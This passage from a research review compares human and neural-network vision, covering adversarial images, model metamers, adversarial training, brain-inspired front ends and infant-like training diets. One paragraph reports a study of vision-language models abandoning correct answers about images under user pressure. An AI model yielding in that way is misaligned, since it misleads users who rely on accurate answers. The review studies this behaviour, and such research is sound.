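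The effect did appear in people, even when no pixel value changed by more than two steps out of 255, but it was tiny. At that size, people chose the version favoured by the alteration 52% of the time, where chance is 50%, while a network that had played no part in making the images chose it 85.3% of the time. Inattention will have weakened the human effect slightly. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest several larger reasons for the difference, including people's richer visual experience, their sense of three-dimensional structure and the recurrent connections in the brain, though the experiment tested none of these.

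The sensitivity that people and networks share does not seem to come from a brain-like design. Veerabadran and colleagues also compared alterations made with a convolutional network to those made with a vision transformer. People found the transformer's alterations more convincing, although its design is based less on the visual system. The researchers think both people and networks have picked up subtle regularities in natural images.

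Other experiments appeared to show a much larger overlap. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked 200 people to guess which of two labels AlexNet had given to each of 48 fooling images. These images look like abstract patterns to people, but a network confidently labels them as familiar objects. People chose correctly 74% of the time. When they had to choose from all 48 labels, 88% of people still did better than chance.

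That second figure counts the people who agreed with the network more often than chance, so it gives little information about how often each one agreed. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that matching AlexNet on two of the 48 images was enough to count as better than chance. On average, people matched it on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing.

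Dujmović and colleagues then made the wrong labels more plausible. One image contained a bright orange curve, and the network labelled it a volcano with more than 99% confidence. The other options were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which can all have a similar curve. Across ten images, people agreed with the network only 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With randomly chosen wrong labels, agreement was 49.8%. People can often see roughly what a network is responding to, such as a colour or a curve, but a feature that is enough for the network to pick one label only narrows people's choice to a group of objects.

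### Images that a network cannot tell apart

A network can also ignore differences that are obvious to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, developed a way to find what a network ignores. They recorded the activity at one stage of a network while it processed a photograph. Then they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the image produced nearly the same activity at that stage. Each stage works only from the output of earlier ones, so everything after the matched stage also matched, including the network's final answer. They called the resulting image a model metamer, after the term in colour research for different mixtures of wavelengths that look identical to people.

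If people ignored the same differences as the network, they would recognise the object in a metamer. They usually did recognise it in metamers matched at an early stage of the network. With metamers matched at the last stages, their choices among 16 categories were close to guessing, and many of the images looked like noise. The study found this pattern in all ten of its standard image networks and in two networks that recognise spoken words.

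Feather and colleagues also found that networks trained without category labels produced unrecognisable metamers, so training with labels does not explain this failure. Networks trained on repainted photographs produced them too, which rules out reliance on texture as the explanation.

Networks don't share this failure, either. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, in a summary of the study, reports that one network's metamers were as unrecognisable to another network as to people. By contrast, different networks tend to fail on the same distorted photographs. A likely reason for the difference is that training doesn't determine how networks should respond to images unlike any photograph, so each can develop its own peculiarities.

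### Training against small changes

The main defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training. At each step, the program looks for the small change to a training image that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the altered image its original label. The quantity to minimise is:

average over training images of (highest loss within distance ε of the image)

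An early version of adversarial training, by Goodfellow and colleagues, reduced a network's error rate on adversarial digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. In Ilyas and colleagues' terms, this training discourages the use of non-robust features, because an attacker can make each of them favor a wrong answer. The network has to rely more on patterns that survive small changes.

Some evidence suggests that such patterns may be closer to the ones people use. Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made metamers considerably easier for people to recognise, while training with random changes of the same size did not. People still recognised the late-stage metamers less well than natural images.

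The gain from adversarial training does not seem to come from robustness itself. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have reliably more recognisable metamers. A network with a simulated visual cortex was about as robust as one with a simple smoothing filter, but its metamers were much harder to recognise. Feather told MIT that the researchers do not really know why adversarial training helps.

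Adversarial training also stabilizes the predictions of networks used to model brain activity. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, used 14 standard networks to predict how regions of the human brain respond to photographs. The networks did about equally well, but an imperceptible change to a photograph of a face could push the predicted response of a face-selective region far outside its normal range. Predictions from adversarially trained networks moved much less. The researchers assumed that real brain responses would stay steady, since they did not show the altered photographs to people in a scanner. Even so, the result is a warning about brain-inspired models, because a network that predicts brain activity well for ordinary photographs can still be as open to these attacks as any other.

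### Robust networks that disagree

A network that resists small changes to an image may still draw the boundary between a lion and a dog in a different place than people do. To test these boundaries, *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) proposed using images on which two networks confidently disagree. A person cannot agree with both, so every clear human answer counts against at least one network. The images need no official right answer, because the researchers only compare the networks' choices with people's.

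Golan and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits and small photographs. When they searched for images that two ordinary classifiers would label differently, they often got images in which people saw no digit. A confident answer to a meaningless image is unlike a human response, but it is weak evidence about category boundaries, because training teaches a classifier to tell objects apart and seldom to recognise that an image contains none.

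Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, chose four leading adversarially trained classifiers, two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). They kept the images meaningful by adjusting the input to BigGAN rather than the pixels directly. BigGAN is an image generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture of a chosen category or a blend of categories. The resulting images looked like objects, though they did not always look natural.

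For each image, the researchers picked two classifiers and gave each a different target, such as "lion" for one and "golden retriever" for the other. An evolutionary search then tried 22 variations at a time, for up to 500 rounds, and moved towards the ones with the lowest score:

score = −log(first classifier's probability for its target) − log(second classifier's probability for its target)

The score reaches zero only if each classifier assigns a probability of 1 to its own target. Four classifiers form six pairs, and eight categories give 56 ordered pairs of targets. With three images for each combination, there were 1,008 images in total (6 × 56 × 3).

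Sixty people then judged the images online with no time limit. Each person saw 168 images and chose between the two target categories for each one, and ten people judged each image. The table shows how well various predictors matched an individual's choices. A "targeted" classifier is one of the two that the image was designed to make disagree.

| Predictor of a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
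| Each of the four classifiers, on images that targeted it | 48.6–51.3% |
| Each of the four classifiers, on images that targeted others | 64.6–72.0% |
| Seventeen further robust classifiers, on average | 67.3% |
| Another person, on average | 81.3% |
| The majority of the other nine people | 85.0–86.8% |

Ambiguous images do not explain the low scores of the targeted classifiers. On images that all ten people put in the same category, the classifiers matched people only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the range was 48.0% to 52.6%. In an analysis that also accounted for how strongly each classifier favoured its answer, the two convolutional networks showed a weak match with people and the transformers showed no reliable match.

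### What the design did and did not force

Each image was built to make two of the four classifiers disagree. Because those two gave opposite answers on every image, each human choice matched exactly one of them, so the four classifiers' scores had to average about 50%. Any single classifier's score could still be higher or lower.

The experiment could have produced a clear winner. A classifier that drew its boundaries where people do would have won nearly all its contests, scoring about 86%, while the other three averaged about 38%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this by simulating human answers from each classifier's preferences in turn, with about as much disagreement between individuals as in the real data. The classifier that supplied the preferences scored between 85.5% and 87.9%, and none of the four came close to that in the real experiment.

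These classifiers could have scored near 50% even if they agreed with people on almost all images in general, because the search may have found the rare images on which one of the two was wrong. The 17 further classifiers give a better idea of the general gap, because the researchers did not use them to make or select the images. Their individual agreement with people ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, all below the 81.3% average between two people. If chance agreement is 50%, the classifiers' average of 67.3% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.35, and the human average to about 0.63.

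Even this comparison probably exaggerates the gap on everyday photographs, because the researchers searched for images that divide robust classifiers without also selecting for images that divide people. The 17 classifiers are of the same general kind as those used in the search, and they agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people.

Among the 17 classifiers, the more robust ones did not reliably match people better. This may be because adversarial training constrains a network's answers only within a small distance of each training photograph, here four steps out of 255 for each pixel value. The generated images can lie much further away, where the training objective does not directly specify the right category. Reznik and colleagues did not test classifiers trained to resist other kinds of change, which might behave differently. They suggest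 trying generative classifiers, which had matched people better in the earlier work on digits and small photographs.

### Whether people have hidden weaknesses too

The comparison between targeted classifiers and people is uneven because classifiers can be tested far more thoroughly. A single search could test up to 11,000 images on two classifiers and get exact probabilities for each image. Nobody has searched one person's vision that way, and no one would sit through a test that long. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, one of the inventors of controversial stimuli, suggested in 2015 that biological vision may have adversarial weaknesses that differ between individuals. If so, images that exploited one person's weakness might look ordinary to everyone else, and averaging over a group would hide the effect.

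Veerabadran and colleagues describe a theoretical argument that any classifier with very many inputs, human or machine, must have adversarial examples if it makes mistakes on noisy or naturally varying images. People do make such mistakes, so the argument implies that they have adversarial examples too. But it doesn't establish how small the changes to an image would have to be, or whether anyone could find them. One way to look might be to use a person's own perceptual judgments to guide the search, as *MAME* does for metamers.

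Reznik and colleagues made no images aimed at a particular person, so their data can't show whether individual people have similar weaknesses. If they do, the near-chance scores of the targeted classifiers would seem less specific to machines. The 14-point gap between the 17 further classifiers and people would still need explaining, because the search targeted neither group.

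## Networks modelled on the visual cortex

Adversarial training makes networks harder to fool but doesn't give them human categories. Copying the visual system more closely might do both, and researchers have tried it at scales ranging from single nerve cells to whole chains of brain areas. These models can succeed in three ways. Their internal activity may match recordings from real neurons. They may resist changes to an image that people barely notice, including deliberate attacks and ordinary blur or noise. They may also make the same errors as people, failing on the same images and giving the same wrong answers. Most studies measure only one or two of these outcomes, and success at one is a poor predictor of success at the others.

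### A simulated first stage

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) first measured how well the internal activity of 30 networks predicted the responses of 102 V1 neurons in macaque monkeys, and how accurate each network remained under very small adversarial changes. The correlation between the two was 0.85, and it was still 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks.

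VOneNet was built to test whether a better model of V1 would make a network more robust. It replaces the first block of an ordinary network with a simulation of V1, whose weights stay fixed while the rest of the network learns from ImageNet.

The simulation starts with Gabor filters, which are small patches of stripes that fade out towards the edges. Each filter has the form:

filter value = exp(−x²/2a² − y²/2b²) × cos(2πfx + φ)

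Here x and y are distances across and along the stripes, a and b set the size of the patch, f sets how fine the stripes are, and φ shifts them sideways. Multiplying the pixels by these values and adding the results gives a large total wherever the image contains matching stripes or edges. An ordinary network learns its first filters from photographs, but Dapello and colleagues drew the orientations, sizes and stripe widths for their filters at random from the distributions that physiologists had measured in monkeys.

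Half of the 512 filter channels then imitate simple cells, which pass on positive totals and replace negative ones with zero. The other half imitate complex cells, each of which takes the totals from two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, squares them and adds the squares. Totals of 3 and 4, for example, give 25. Moving the edge slightly might change the totals to 5 and 0, which also give 25. A complex cell therefore detects an edge without registering exactly where it is.

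The last step adds random noise, because a real neuron responds differently each time an animal sees the same image. The variance of the noise equals the unit's activity, as it roughly does in the cortex. Dapello and colleagues scaled the average response to 0.324 spikes, the average for monkey neurons over 25 milliseconds. The noise at that level has a standard deviation of about 0.57, so it is typically larger than the signal. Later layers therefore have to combine the responses of many units.

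The researchers added this front end to ResNet-50, AlexNet and CORnet-S, and all three became more resistant to adversarial attacks while losing little accuracy on clean images. They then tested the modified ResNet-50 on a benchmark that averages accuracy under attack with accuracy on 15 ordinary corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. The modified network scored 18 percentage points higher than the plain ResNet-50 and about 3 points higher than the best earlier method.

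Each of the earlier methods mainly helped with one kind of image change. An adversarially trained network did best under attack but lost accuracy on ordinary corruptions. Training on noisy and repainted images gave the best results on corruptions but almost no gain under attack. VOneNet had the best average because it improved on both, though its gains on corruptions were fairly modest.

### Stronger attacks

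The attacks in that benchmark were weak. They changed each pixel by between 1/1020 and 1/255 of the range from black to white, whereas researchers usually test adversarial defences on ImageNet with changes of up to 4/255. A change of 1/1020 is a quarter of the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The benchmark also included attacks that limit the total change across the image.

In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) tested the V1 front end on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. They allowed changes of up to 8/255, the standard limit for that dataset. Their main attack repeats the fast gradient sign method in 20 small steps. They also used AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, one of which works without knowledge of the network's weights.

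The researchers built a competing front end from wavelets, which are short wave-like patterns at several scales and orientations. The wavelets' parameters come from mathematics and are not fitted to neurons. The researchers added noise of constant strength after this layer and adjusted only that strength.

| Network | Clean images | 20-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated V1 with neural noise | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
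| Wavelets with weak noise | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Wavelets with stronger noise | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Wavelets without noise | 76.4% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

The simulated V1's accuracy fell to 9.5%, about chance. This still shows a little robustness, because an attacker can reduce an undefended network's accuracy to zero. The wavelet layer with weak noise was more than twice as accurate as the simulated V1 under the 20-step attack and nearly as accurate on clean images.

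The networks with noise did better on AutoAttack, which is supposed to be the harder test, probably because the noise hampered the attack. A real attacker would choose whichever method worked, so the lower figure for each network is the fairer one. By that standard, wavelets with the stronger noise came close to adversarial training (24.8% against 26.2%) but were much less accurate on clean images.

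Su and Kempe used a small three-layer network behind each front end, so their results may not carry over exactly to ImageNet. The title also overstates the contrast between physics and biology, because Gabor filters are closely related to wavelets and both front ends needed noise to withstand attack. The comparison is stronger evidence against fitting the filters to monkey neurons in detail than against using noisy striped filters in general.

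Noise makes any such test difficult to interpret. An attack that follows the slope of the loss can fail because randomness obscures the slope, even if a damaging change exists nearby. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, could not run AutoAttack on seven VOneNet models for a similar reason, and suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated the models' robustness. To avoid such an overestimate, Dapello and colleagues had averaged ten estimates of the slope at every step and confirmed that larger attacks eventually reduced accuracy to zero. Much of the robustness also remained when they switched off the noise only during the attack, which suggests that training with noise had changed what the later layers learned. VOneNet's resistance to attack therefore seems real but small.

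### What the monkey data add

The details of real neurons matter more for ordinary corruptions. In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) removed the noise from the V1 front end and compared two versions, one with filter properties drawn from the monkey measurements and the other with properties drawn evenly from the same range. Both used a ResNet-18 as the rest of the network and were tested on a reduced version of ImageNet with 15 kinds of corruption.

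On corrupted images, the version based on monkey measurements was 7.85% more accurate, in relative terms, than an ordinary ResNet-18, and the evenly sampled version was 8.72% less accurate than the monkey version. These figures imply that V1-style filters with the wrong mix of properties gave no benefit. The monkey version was ahead on all 15 corruptions. Sampling evenly produces many filters with very fine stripes and very small patches, a combination that is rare in monkeys, and those filters respond strongly enough to dominate the input to later layers.

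Simulating the eye as well as V1 further improves accuracy on corrupted images. In *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) simulated the retina and the relay station between the eye and the cortex, including their adjustments to local brightness and contrast. With a ResNet-18, the V1 block alone raised accuracy on corrupted images by 10.3% in relative terms, the simulated retina alone by 12.7%, and the two together by 18.1%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 4%. With a different network behind it, the V1 block alone gained only 2.8%, so the benefit depends a good deal on the network that follows the simulated stage.

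These experiments measured accuracy, but a network can recognise more noisy images without missing the same ones as people. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* reports a more direct test. Training on blurred images had only a limited effect on how human-like a network's object recognition was. The researchers suspected that the network lacked the brain's early filters, which respond to both coarse and fine detail, so they added the V1 block to supply them. The results hardly changed, either on images filtered to keep certain levels of detail or on tests of shape.

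One reason may be that a brain-like first stage does not make the rest of the network more brain-like. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* examines how networks represent successive frames of a video. The frames trace a path through the space of possible activity patterns, and biological vision tends to straighten that path. In a network with the V1 front end followed by a CORnet, the V1 stage straightened the path, but the later layers bent it again.

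### Copying the layout of the brain

CORnet-S, which Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, has four blocks that correspond to V1, V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), successive areas on the brain's main route for recognising objects. The last three blocks have recurrent connections. The researchers varied the circuitry and found that these connections were the main factor in both the network's accuracy and its score on the Brain-Score benchmark. CORnet-S ranked first on Brain-Score, and the researchers called it the best current model of this part of the primate brain.

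Its errors were another matter. On the composites of shape and texture, Geirhos and colleagues obtained these values of kappa:

| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S made errors much like those of a standard network with no recurrence, and its errors were slightly less human than those of AlexNet, which was seven years older. Its highest agreement with any person was below the lowest agreement between two people. As with ResNet-50, low accuracy on the composites limits how high its kappa with people could have been, and the rule for combining narrow categories probably inflated the agreement between the networks. But a network that recognised objects by shape, as people do, would have been more accurate on these images.

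CORnet-S did better on other comparisons with behaviour. It captured differences in how long primates take to resolve images, and it scored well on an earlier analysis of which images are difficult. That analysis pooled many people's answers before comparing them with the model's, whereas kappa compares the model with one person at a time. Geirhos and colleagues also checked kappa against six Brain-Score measures and found a weak relationship at best, so a high score for matching neurons did little to predict which models would make humanlike errors.

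*Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) studies FlyNet, a network that copies a fly's visual system almost connection by connection, using a map of its synapses. FlyNet needed up to 100,000 times fewer calculations than RAFT, a standard network for tracking motion in video, and it withstood ordinary video corruptions well for its size. It was still vulnerable to adversarial attack, and recurrent networks without the fly's wiring were more robust in almost every test.

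FlyNet's failures have a biological counterpart in the reverse-phi illusion, in which a pattern that flips between light and dark as it moves appears to travel backwards. The illusion and the adversarial patterns both reversed the same simple statistic of motion in FlyNet's input. Images designed to reverse that statistic fooled the network even when the researchers had no access to it while making them. The attack and the illusion therefore seem to exploit the same weakness in the circuit. Researchers could test whether the adversarial patterns would also fool a living fly.

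### Training on recordings from monkeys

Researchers can also copy the brain through the training signal, by penalising a network for mismatches with neural recordings. With recordings from three areas, the loss is:

total loss = classification loss + λ₁ × mismatch with V1 + λ₂ × mismatch with V4 + λ₃ × mismatch with IT

The λ values set the weight given to each area. Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026), in *Monkey upload*, applied this approach to CORnet-Z, a simpler relative of CORnet-S. Their V1 recordings came from 166 neurons in two macaques, and their V4 and IT recordings covered a total of 256 sites. They trained each version ten times and tested it on 19 kinds of image corruption.

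The gains depended on how the researchers measured the mismatch. Training with all three areas improved accuracy on only four of the 19 corruptions with one measure, two with another and none with the third. The network was also weak on clean images, with about 45% accuracy across 100 categories.

Jain and colleagues describe an earlier team's finding that V1 recordings made a network more accurate and better able to cope with wrong labels in its training data, but that random data with similar statistics helped about as much. The extra task may simply have kept the network from fitting its training images too closely. In Jain and colleagues' own experiments, scrambling the recordings badly hurt one of the three versions, slightly affected another and made no difference to the third. Some of the improvement may therefore have little to do with what the monkeys' neurons represent.

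The best evidence that training a network to match neurons can make its behaviour more human comes from a 2022 study by Joel Dapello, Kohitij Kar and colleagues, which Jain and colleagues also review. The researchers trained the later stages of CORnet-S to match recordings from IT. The network then matched IT better on images and animals not used in training, resisted adversarial attacks better and came closer to human behaviour on several benchmarks.

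That makes IT a more promising source than V1, which is plausible because IT lies much closer to the point where the brain identifies an object. However, the original CORnet-S also did well on some behavioural measures while its kappa with people was near zero, so a better score on a behavioural benchmark need not mean that the network now fails on the same images as people do.

The robustness that a network can gain from imitating neurons may also be limited. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) describes a search for small pixel changes that would disturb individual sites in monkey IT, and proposes that adversarially trained networks may already be as stable as those neurons. If so, a better copy of IT would not necessarily be harder to fool than the best ordinary defences.

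### Whether brain-like models resist attack

Models differ in too many ways for comparisons between individual ones to show whether those that resemble the brain are generally more robust. Hoak and colleagues looked for this relationship across 118 models, using 106 benchmarks from the Brain-Score collection. Some benchmarks compare a model's activity with that of neurons, some compare its behaviour with people's, and others measure performance on engineering tasks such as recognising distorted images. For each model, they averaged the scores within each group and compared the averages with its accuracy under AutoAttack at three strengths, up to 1/255.

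The average scores explained little of the variation in robustness between models. Similarity to neurons explained at most 13%, and the engineering scores explained up to 27%. Similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% under the weakest attack and had no statistically significant relationship with robustness under the other two. Many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness under the stronger attacks, so models that behaved more like people on those tests tended to be easier to fool.

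A few benchmarks predicted robustness much better, including how well a model matched the responses of V1 and V2 neurons to textures, and how often it chose shape over texture on composite images. This helps to explain why the averages were weak predictors even though the correlation that started the VOneNet project was strong. Dapello and colleagues had also used V1 responses to textures and noise. Resemblance to the brain in how a model handles texture may predict robustness, but the relationship disappears when researchers average in dozens of other comparisons.

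Resistance can also mean holding to a correct answer when a user disputes it. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 vision-language models for sycophancy, the tendency to give up such an answer under social pressure. In 6,400 two-step exchanges with each model, the user tried to persuade it to deny what an image showed. The researchers also measured how well the visual part of each model predicted brain scans of eight people.

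Models that better matched the early visual areas V1 to V3 were less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.441. Shah and colleagues suggest that a faithful record of the image helps a model resist pressure. The evidence is thin. Overall similarity to the brain had no significant relationship with sycophancy. The confidence interval for the early areas, −0.740 to −0.031, only just excludes zero, and by the usual significance test a correlation of that size among 12 unrelated models would arise by chance about 15% of the time. They also checked six brain regions against five kinds of pressure, and only one of the 30 combinations was significant, with a p-value of 0.040. One or two such results would be expected by chance. A trial that changed a model's early visual processing and then measured its sycophancy would be far more informative.

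### The evidence behind a decision

A model can predict neurons well by matching features that have nothing to do with recognising objects. Qian and colleagues designed a measure, decision variable correlation, that leaves such features out. For two categories, such as cars and planes, they find the direction in an observer's neural activity that best separates them. An image's position along that direction is its decision variable, which expresses how strongly the activity favours "car" over "plane". They then correlate two observers' decision variables across images of a single category, so that being able to tell cars from planes isn't enough to produce a high correlation. Among the car images, for example, the correlation is high only if the ones that most strongly favour "car" for one observer also do so for the other.

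Noise in the recordings would make any two observers look less alike, so the researchers split each observer's units into halves and calculate:

corrected correlation = correlation between observers / correlation between halves of the same observer

If the halves of each observer correlate at 0.6 and the observers correlate at 0.3, for example, the corrected value is 0.5.

The recordings came from V4 and IT in two macaques, with 100 neurons each, as the animals looked at 3,200 images from eight categories.

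| Comparison | Average decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| The two monkeys | 0.57 |
| Monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet | 0.29 |
| Monkeys and 9 adversarially trained networks | 0.27 |
| Monkeys and 13 networks trained on larger collections | 0.24 |
| Pairs of adversarially trained networks | 0.69 |

Adversarial training made networks more like one another but no more like monkeys. Among the 43 ImageNet networks, the more accurate ones were less like monkeys (correlation −0.70). Linsley and colleagues found a similar decline in other neural recordings.

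Adversarially trained networks do well, however, on standard tests of neural prediction. Dapello and colleagues found that they predicted V1 better than any other trained network in their comparison, and *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* reports that adversarial training improved predictions for both V1 and V4. These findings are compatible with the decision variable correlation results. A network can score well on neural prediction by matching anything that makes neurons respond, including fine texture and contrast, whereas decision variable correlation counts only what helps to separate categories. Human judgments fit the decision variable correlation results better, since the robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested often disagreed with people. Adversarially trained networks can thus match early visual neurons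 and resist attacks without sharing people's category boundaries.

The monkeys' figure of 0.57 comes from one pair of animals. The monkeys only looked at the images, so their "decisions" were read from their neurons with a simple classifier. When Qian and colleagues converted these decisions into right and wrong answers, kappa was 0.22 between the monkeys, 0.13 between monkeys and networks, and 0.23 between networks. The gap between networks and monkeys remained, but unlike on the composites, the networks did not look unusually alike.

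### What should count as brain-aligned

Researchers disagree about what makes a model "brain-aligned" because the many measures in use give different answers. In 2025, Jenelle Feather and colleagues proposed the NeuroAI Turing Test, which a model passes if its activity resembles a person's brain activity as closely as another person's does. The test applies the idea of the human-human ceiling for errors to neural activity.

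Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, argue that the usual scores make such a test too easy. They compared 47 models with brain scans of ten people who had watched more than 1,000 short video clips. One measure was how well a weighted combination of a model's features predicts activity in each brain area. In almost every area, the best models predicted activity at least as well as another person's brain did. Models with very different designs and training also had practically the same scores, even though they cannot plausibly all work the way the brain does.

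One proposed additional requirement is that a model layer standing in for V1 should resemble all the other visual areas to the same relative degree as V1 does. Each visual area resembles some areas more closely than others, and this profile is very similar from one person to the next. Even top-ranked models often failed this test, and models that had tied on the usual scores got very different results. A second measure, which compares how different the clips are from one another in the model and in the brain, had shown no such ceiling, so part of the disagreement is about which measure to trust.

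How strict the standard should be depends on its purpose. Höfling and colleagues distinguish a tool that predicts brain activity from a model of how the brain computes. A scientist who wants to know which pictures will excite a brain area needs only the tool, and existing scores may be good enough to choose one. The claim that a network recognises objects as the brain does needs more evidence. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) reaches a similar view by breaking brain responses into components and checking which of them a model can recover. Two models with the same overall score may recover different components and miss some that could be recovered from another person's brain responses.

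These stricter tests still compare only patterns of activity, not the answers a model gives, so a model could pass both and still classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

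## A network trained with an infant's eyesight

Newborns have blurry vision, see little colour and detect only the strongest contrasts, whereas most networks receive sharp, colourful photographs throughout training. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference explains some of the networks' unfamiliar errors. They kept standard networks and changed only the training images, unlike VOneNet, which copied part of the brain's circuitry. They filtered the images to simulate how human eyesight matures from birth to age 25, a schedule they call the developmental visual diet.

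### From eye tests to image filters

The researchers collected published measurements of three abilities at different ages: acuity (how fine a detail a person can make out), contrast sensitivity (how faint a pattern they can detect) and colour vision. They fitted a smooth curve to each set of measurements and used the curves to control three filters.

The first filter blurs the image. Eye tests express acuity as a fraction. Someone with 20/600 vision has to stand 20 feet away to see what a person with normal sight can see from 600 feet. The width of the blur, in pixels, is:

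blur = 4 × (20/600) × image width / (100 × acuity)

For an image 224 pixels wide, 20/600 vision gives a blur of about 9 pixels. Normal 20/20 vision gives a blur of 0.3 pixels, which is hardly noticeable.

The colour filter mixes the photograph with a grey copy of itself, and the share of colour rises from 0% in newborns to 100% in adults.

The contrast filter relies on the fact that any image is a sum of striped patterns of different widths, directions and strengths. It deletes every pattern whose power falls below a threshold:

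threshold = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P is the power of the strongest pattern, C is contrast sensitivity at that age as a fraction of its adult peak, and t is age in months. The researchers choose β and λ. Suppose β is 0.0001 and λ is 100. If C is 0 at birth, the filter deletes every pattern with less than one ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's power. If C has reached 0.8 at 200 months, that threshold is a tenth as high. When C reaches 1, the filter deletes nothing.

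The shapes of the curves come from real children, but Lu and colleagues chose the strength of the contrast filter and the pace of development by testing 48 combinations of settings on a collection of 280,000 images. They picked three that balanced shape bias and accuracy differently. Every network went through its training images 300 times. In the most shape-driven version, each pass counted as one month, so childhood lasted throughout training. In the most accurate version, each pass counted as four months, so the network had adult eyesight after 75 passes. The diet therefore simulates infancy only loosely, and Lu and colleagues say that it does not reproduce what infants see.

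### More shape, at varying cost

Because Lu and colleagues chose the settings by their shape bias, the result could have held only for the small collection. They therefore applied the three settings unchanged to a ResNet-50 trained on ecoset. *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models* (Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues, 2021) describes ecoset as 1.5 million images in 565 categories chosen to reflect what matters to people. All the tests used sharp images in full colour.

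Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. The most accurate version of the diet raised shape bias to 0.70 and accuracy to 65.0%. A balanced version reached 0.83 but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. The most shape-driven version reached 0.90, about the level of young children and not far below the adult average of 0.96.

The balanced diet also raised shape bias in eight other network designs, including two vision transformers. The preference for texture depends heavily on which features are useful in the training images. The ResNet-50's structure, labels and end-to-end training stayed the same throughout, so none of these makes the preference inevitable. When blur and weak contrast hide texture early in training, the network has to lower its loss another way, and it keeps much of that solution after the texture returns.

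### Contrast matters more than blur

Earlier work on infant-like training focused on blur. To find out which of the three filters produced the gain, Lu and colleagues trained the balanced version with different combinations of them, running each combination once.

| Filters used in training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Acuity | 0.41 |
| Acuity and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast | 0.73 |
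| All three | 0.85 |

Their explanation is that strong coarse patterns mostly carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones add little beyond uniform texture. Blur keeps both, and the contrast filter keeps only the strong ones. But contrast sensitivity also matures more slowly than acuity, so the contrast filter acts on the network for longer, which could also explain the result. Testing a blur filter that fades just as slowly would help to separate the two explanations.

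Lu and colleagues also trained a network with the same filters in random order. After about 20 simulated months, the network trained in the natural order had a consistently higher shape bias. The order of the filters therefore matters, in addition to the variety they add to the training images.

In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) independently found that the order of training matters. They trained networks on unlabelled videos that went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, and rewarded the networks for responding similarly to neighbouring frames. When only the colour changed, the networks' error score on corrupted images was 84.8% in the natural order, 87.3% in random order and 94.1% in reverse. With full colour throughout, it was 90.8%. Random order therefore gave more than half of the natural order's improvement over full colour.

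Cai and colleagues' networks gained much less shape bias. After training on video from a camera worn by a young child, the best of four networks scored 0.45, against 0.41 for the same network with ordinary training. They tested only three categories, and their formula gives lower scores than the usual one because it also counts images on which only a rival network chose the shape or the texture. Still, given Lu and colleagues' results, one would expect a small gain, since this schedule had no contrast filter.

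The evidence on blur gives less support to training in the order that infant vision develops. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* reports little benefit from moving from blurred to sharp images, and better results from mixing the two throughout. Jang and Tong (2024) offer a reason in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*. In their earlier experiments, a network that progressed from blurred to clear images could recognise blurred objects at first but soon lost the ability, as it came to rely on fine detail. When they kept strong blur throughout training, alongside clear images, the networks chose shape more than 60% of the time. Weak blur had only a small effect. Blur may therefore have to be strong and continue throughout training, while a slowly fading contrast filter has a more lasting effect.

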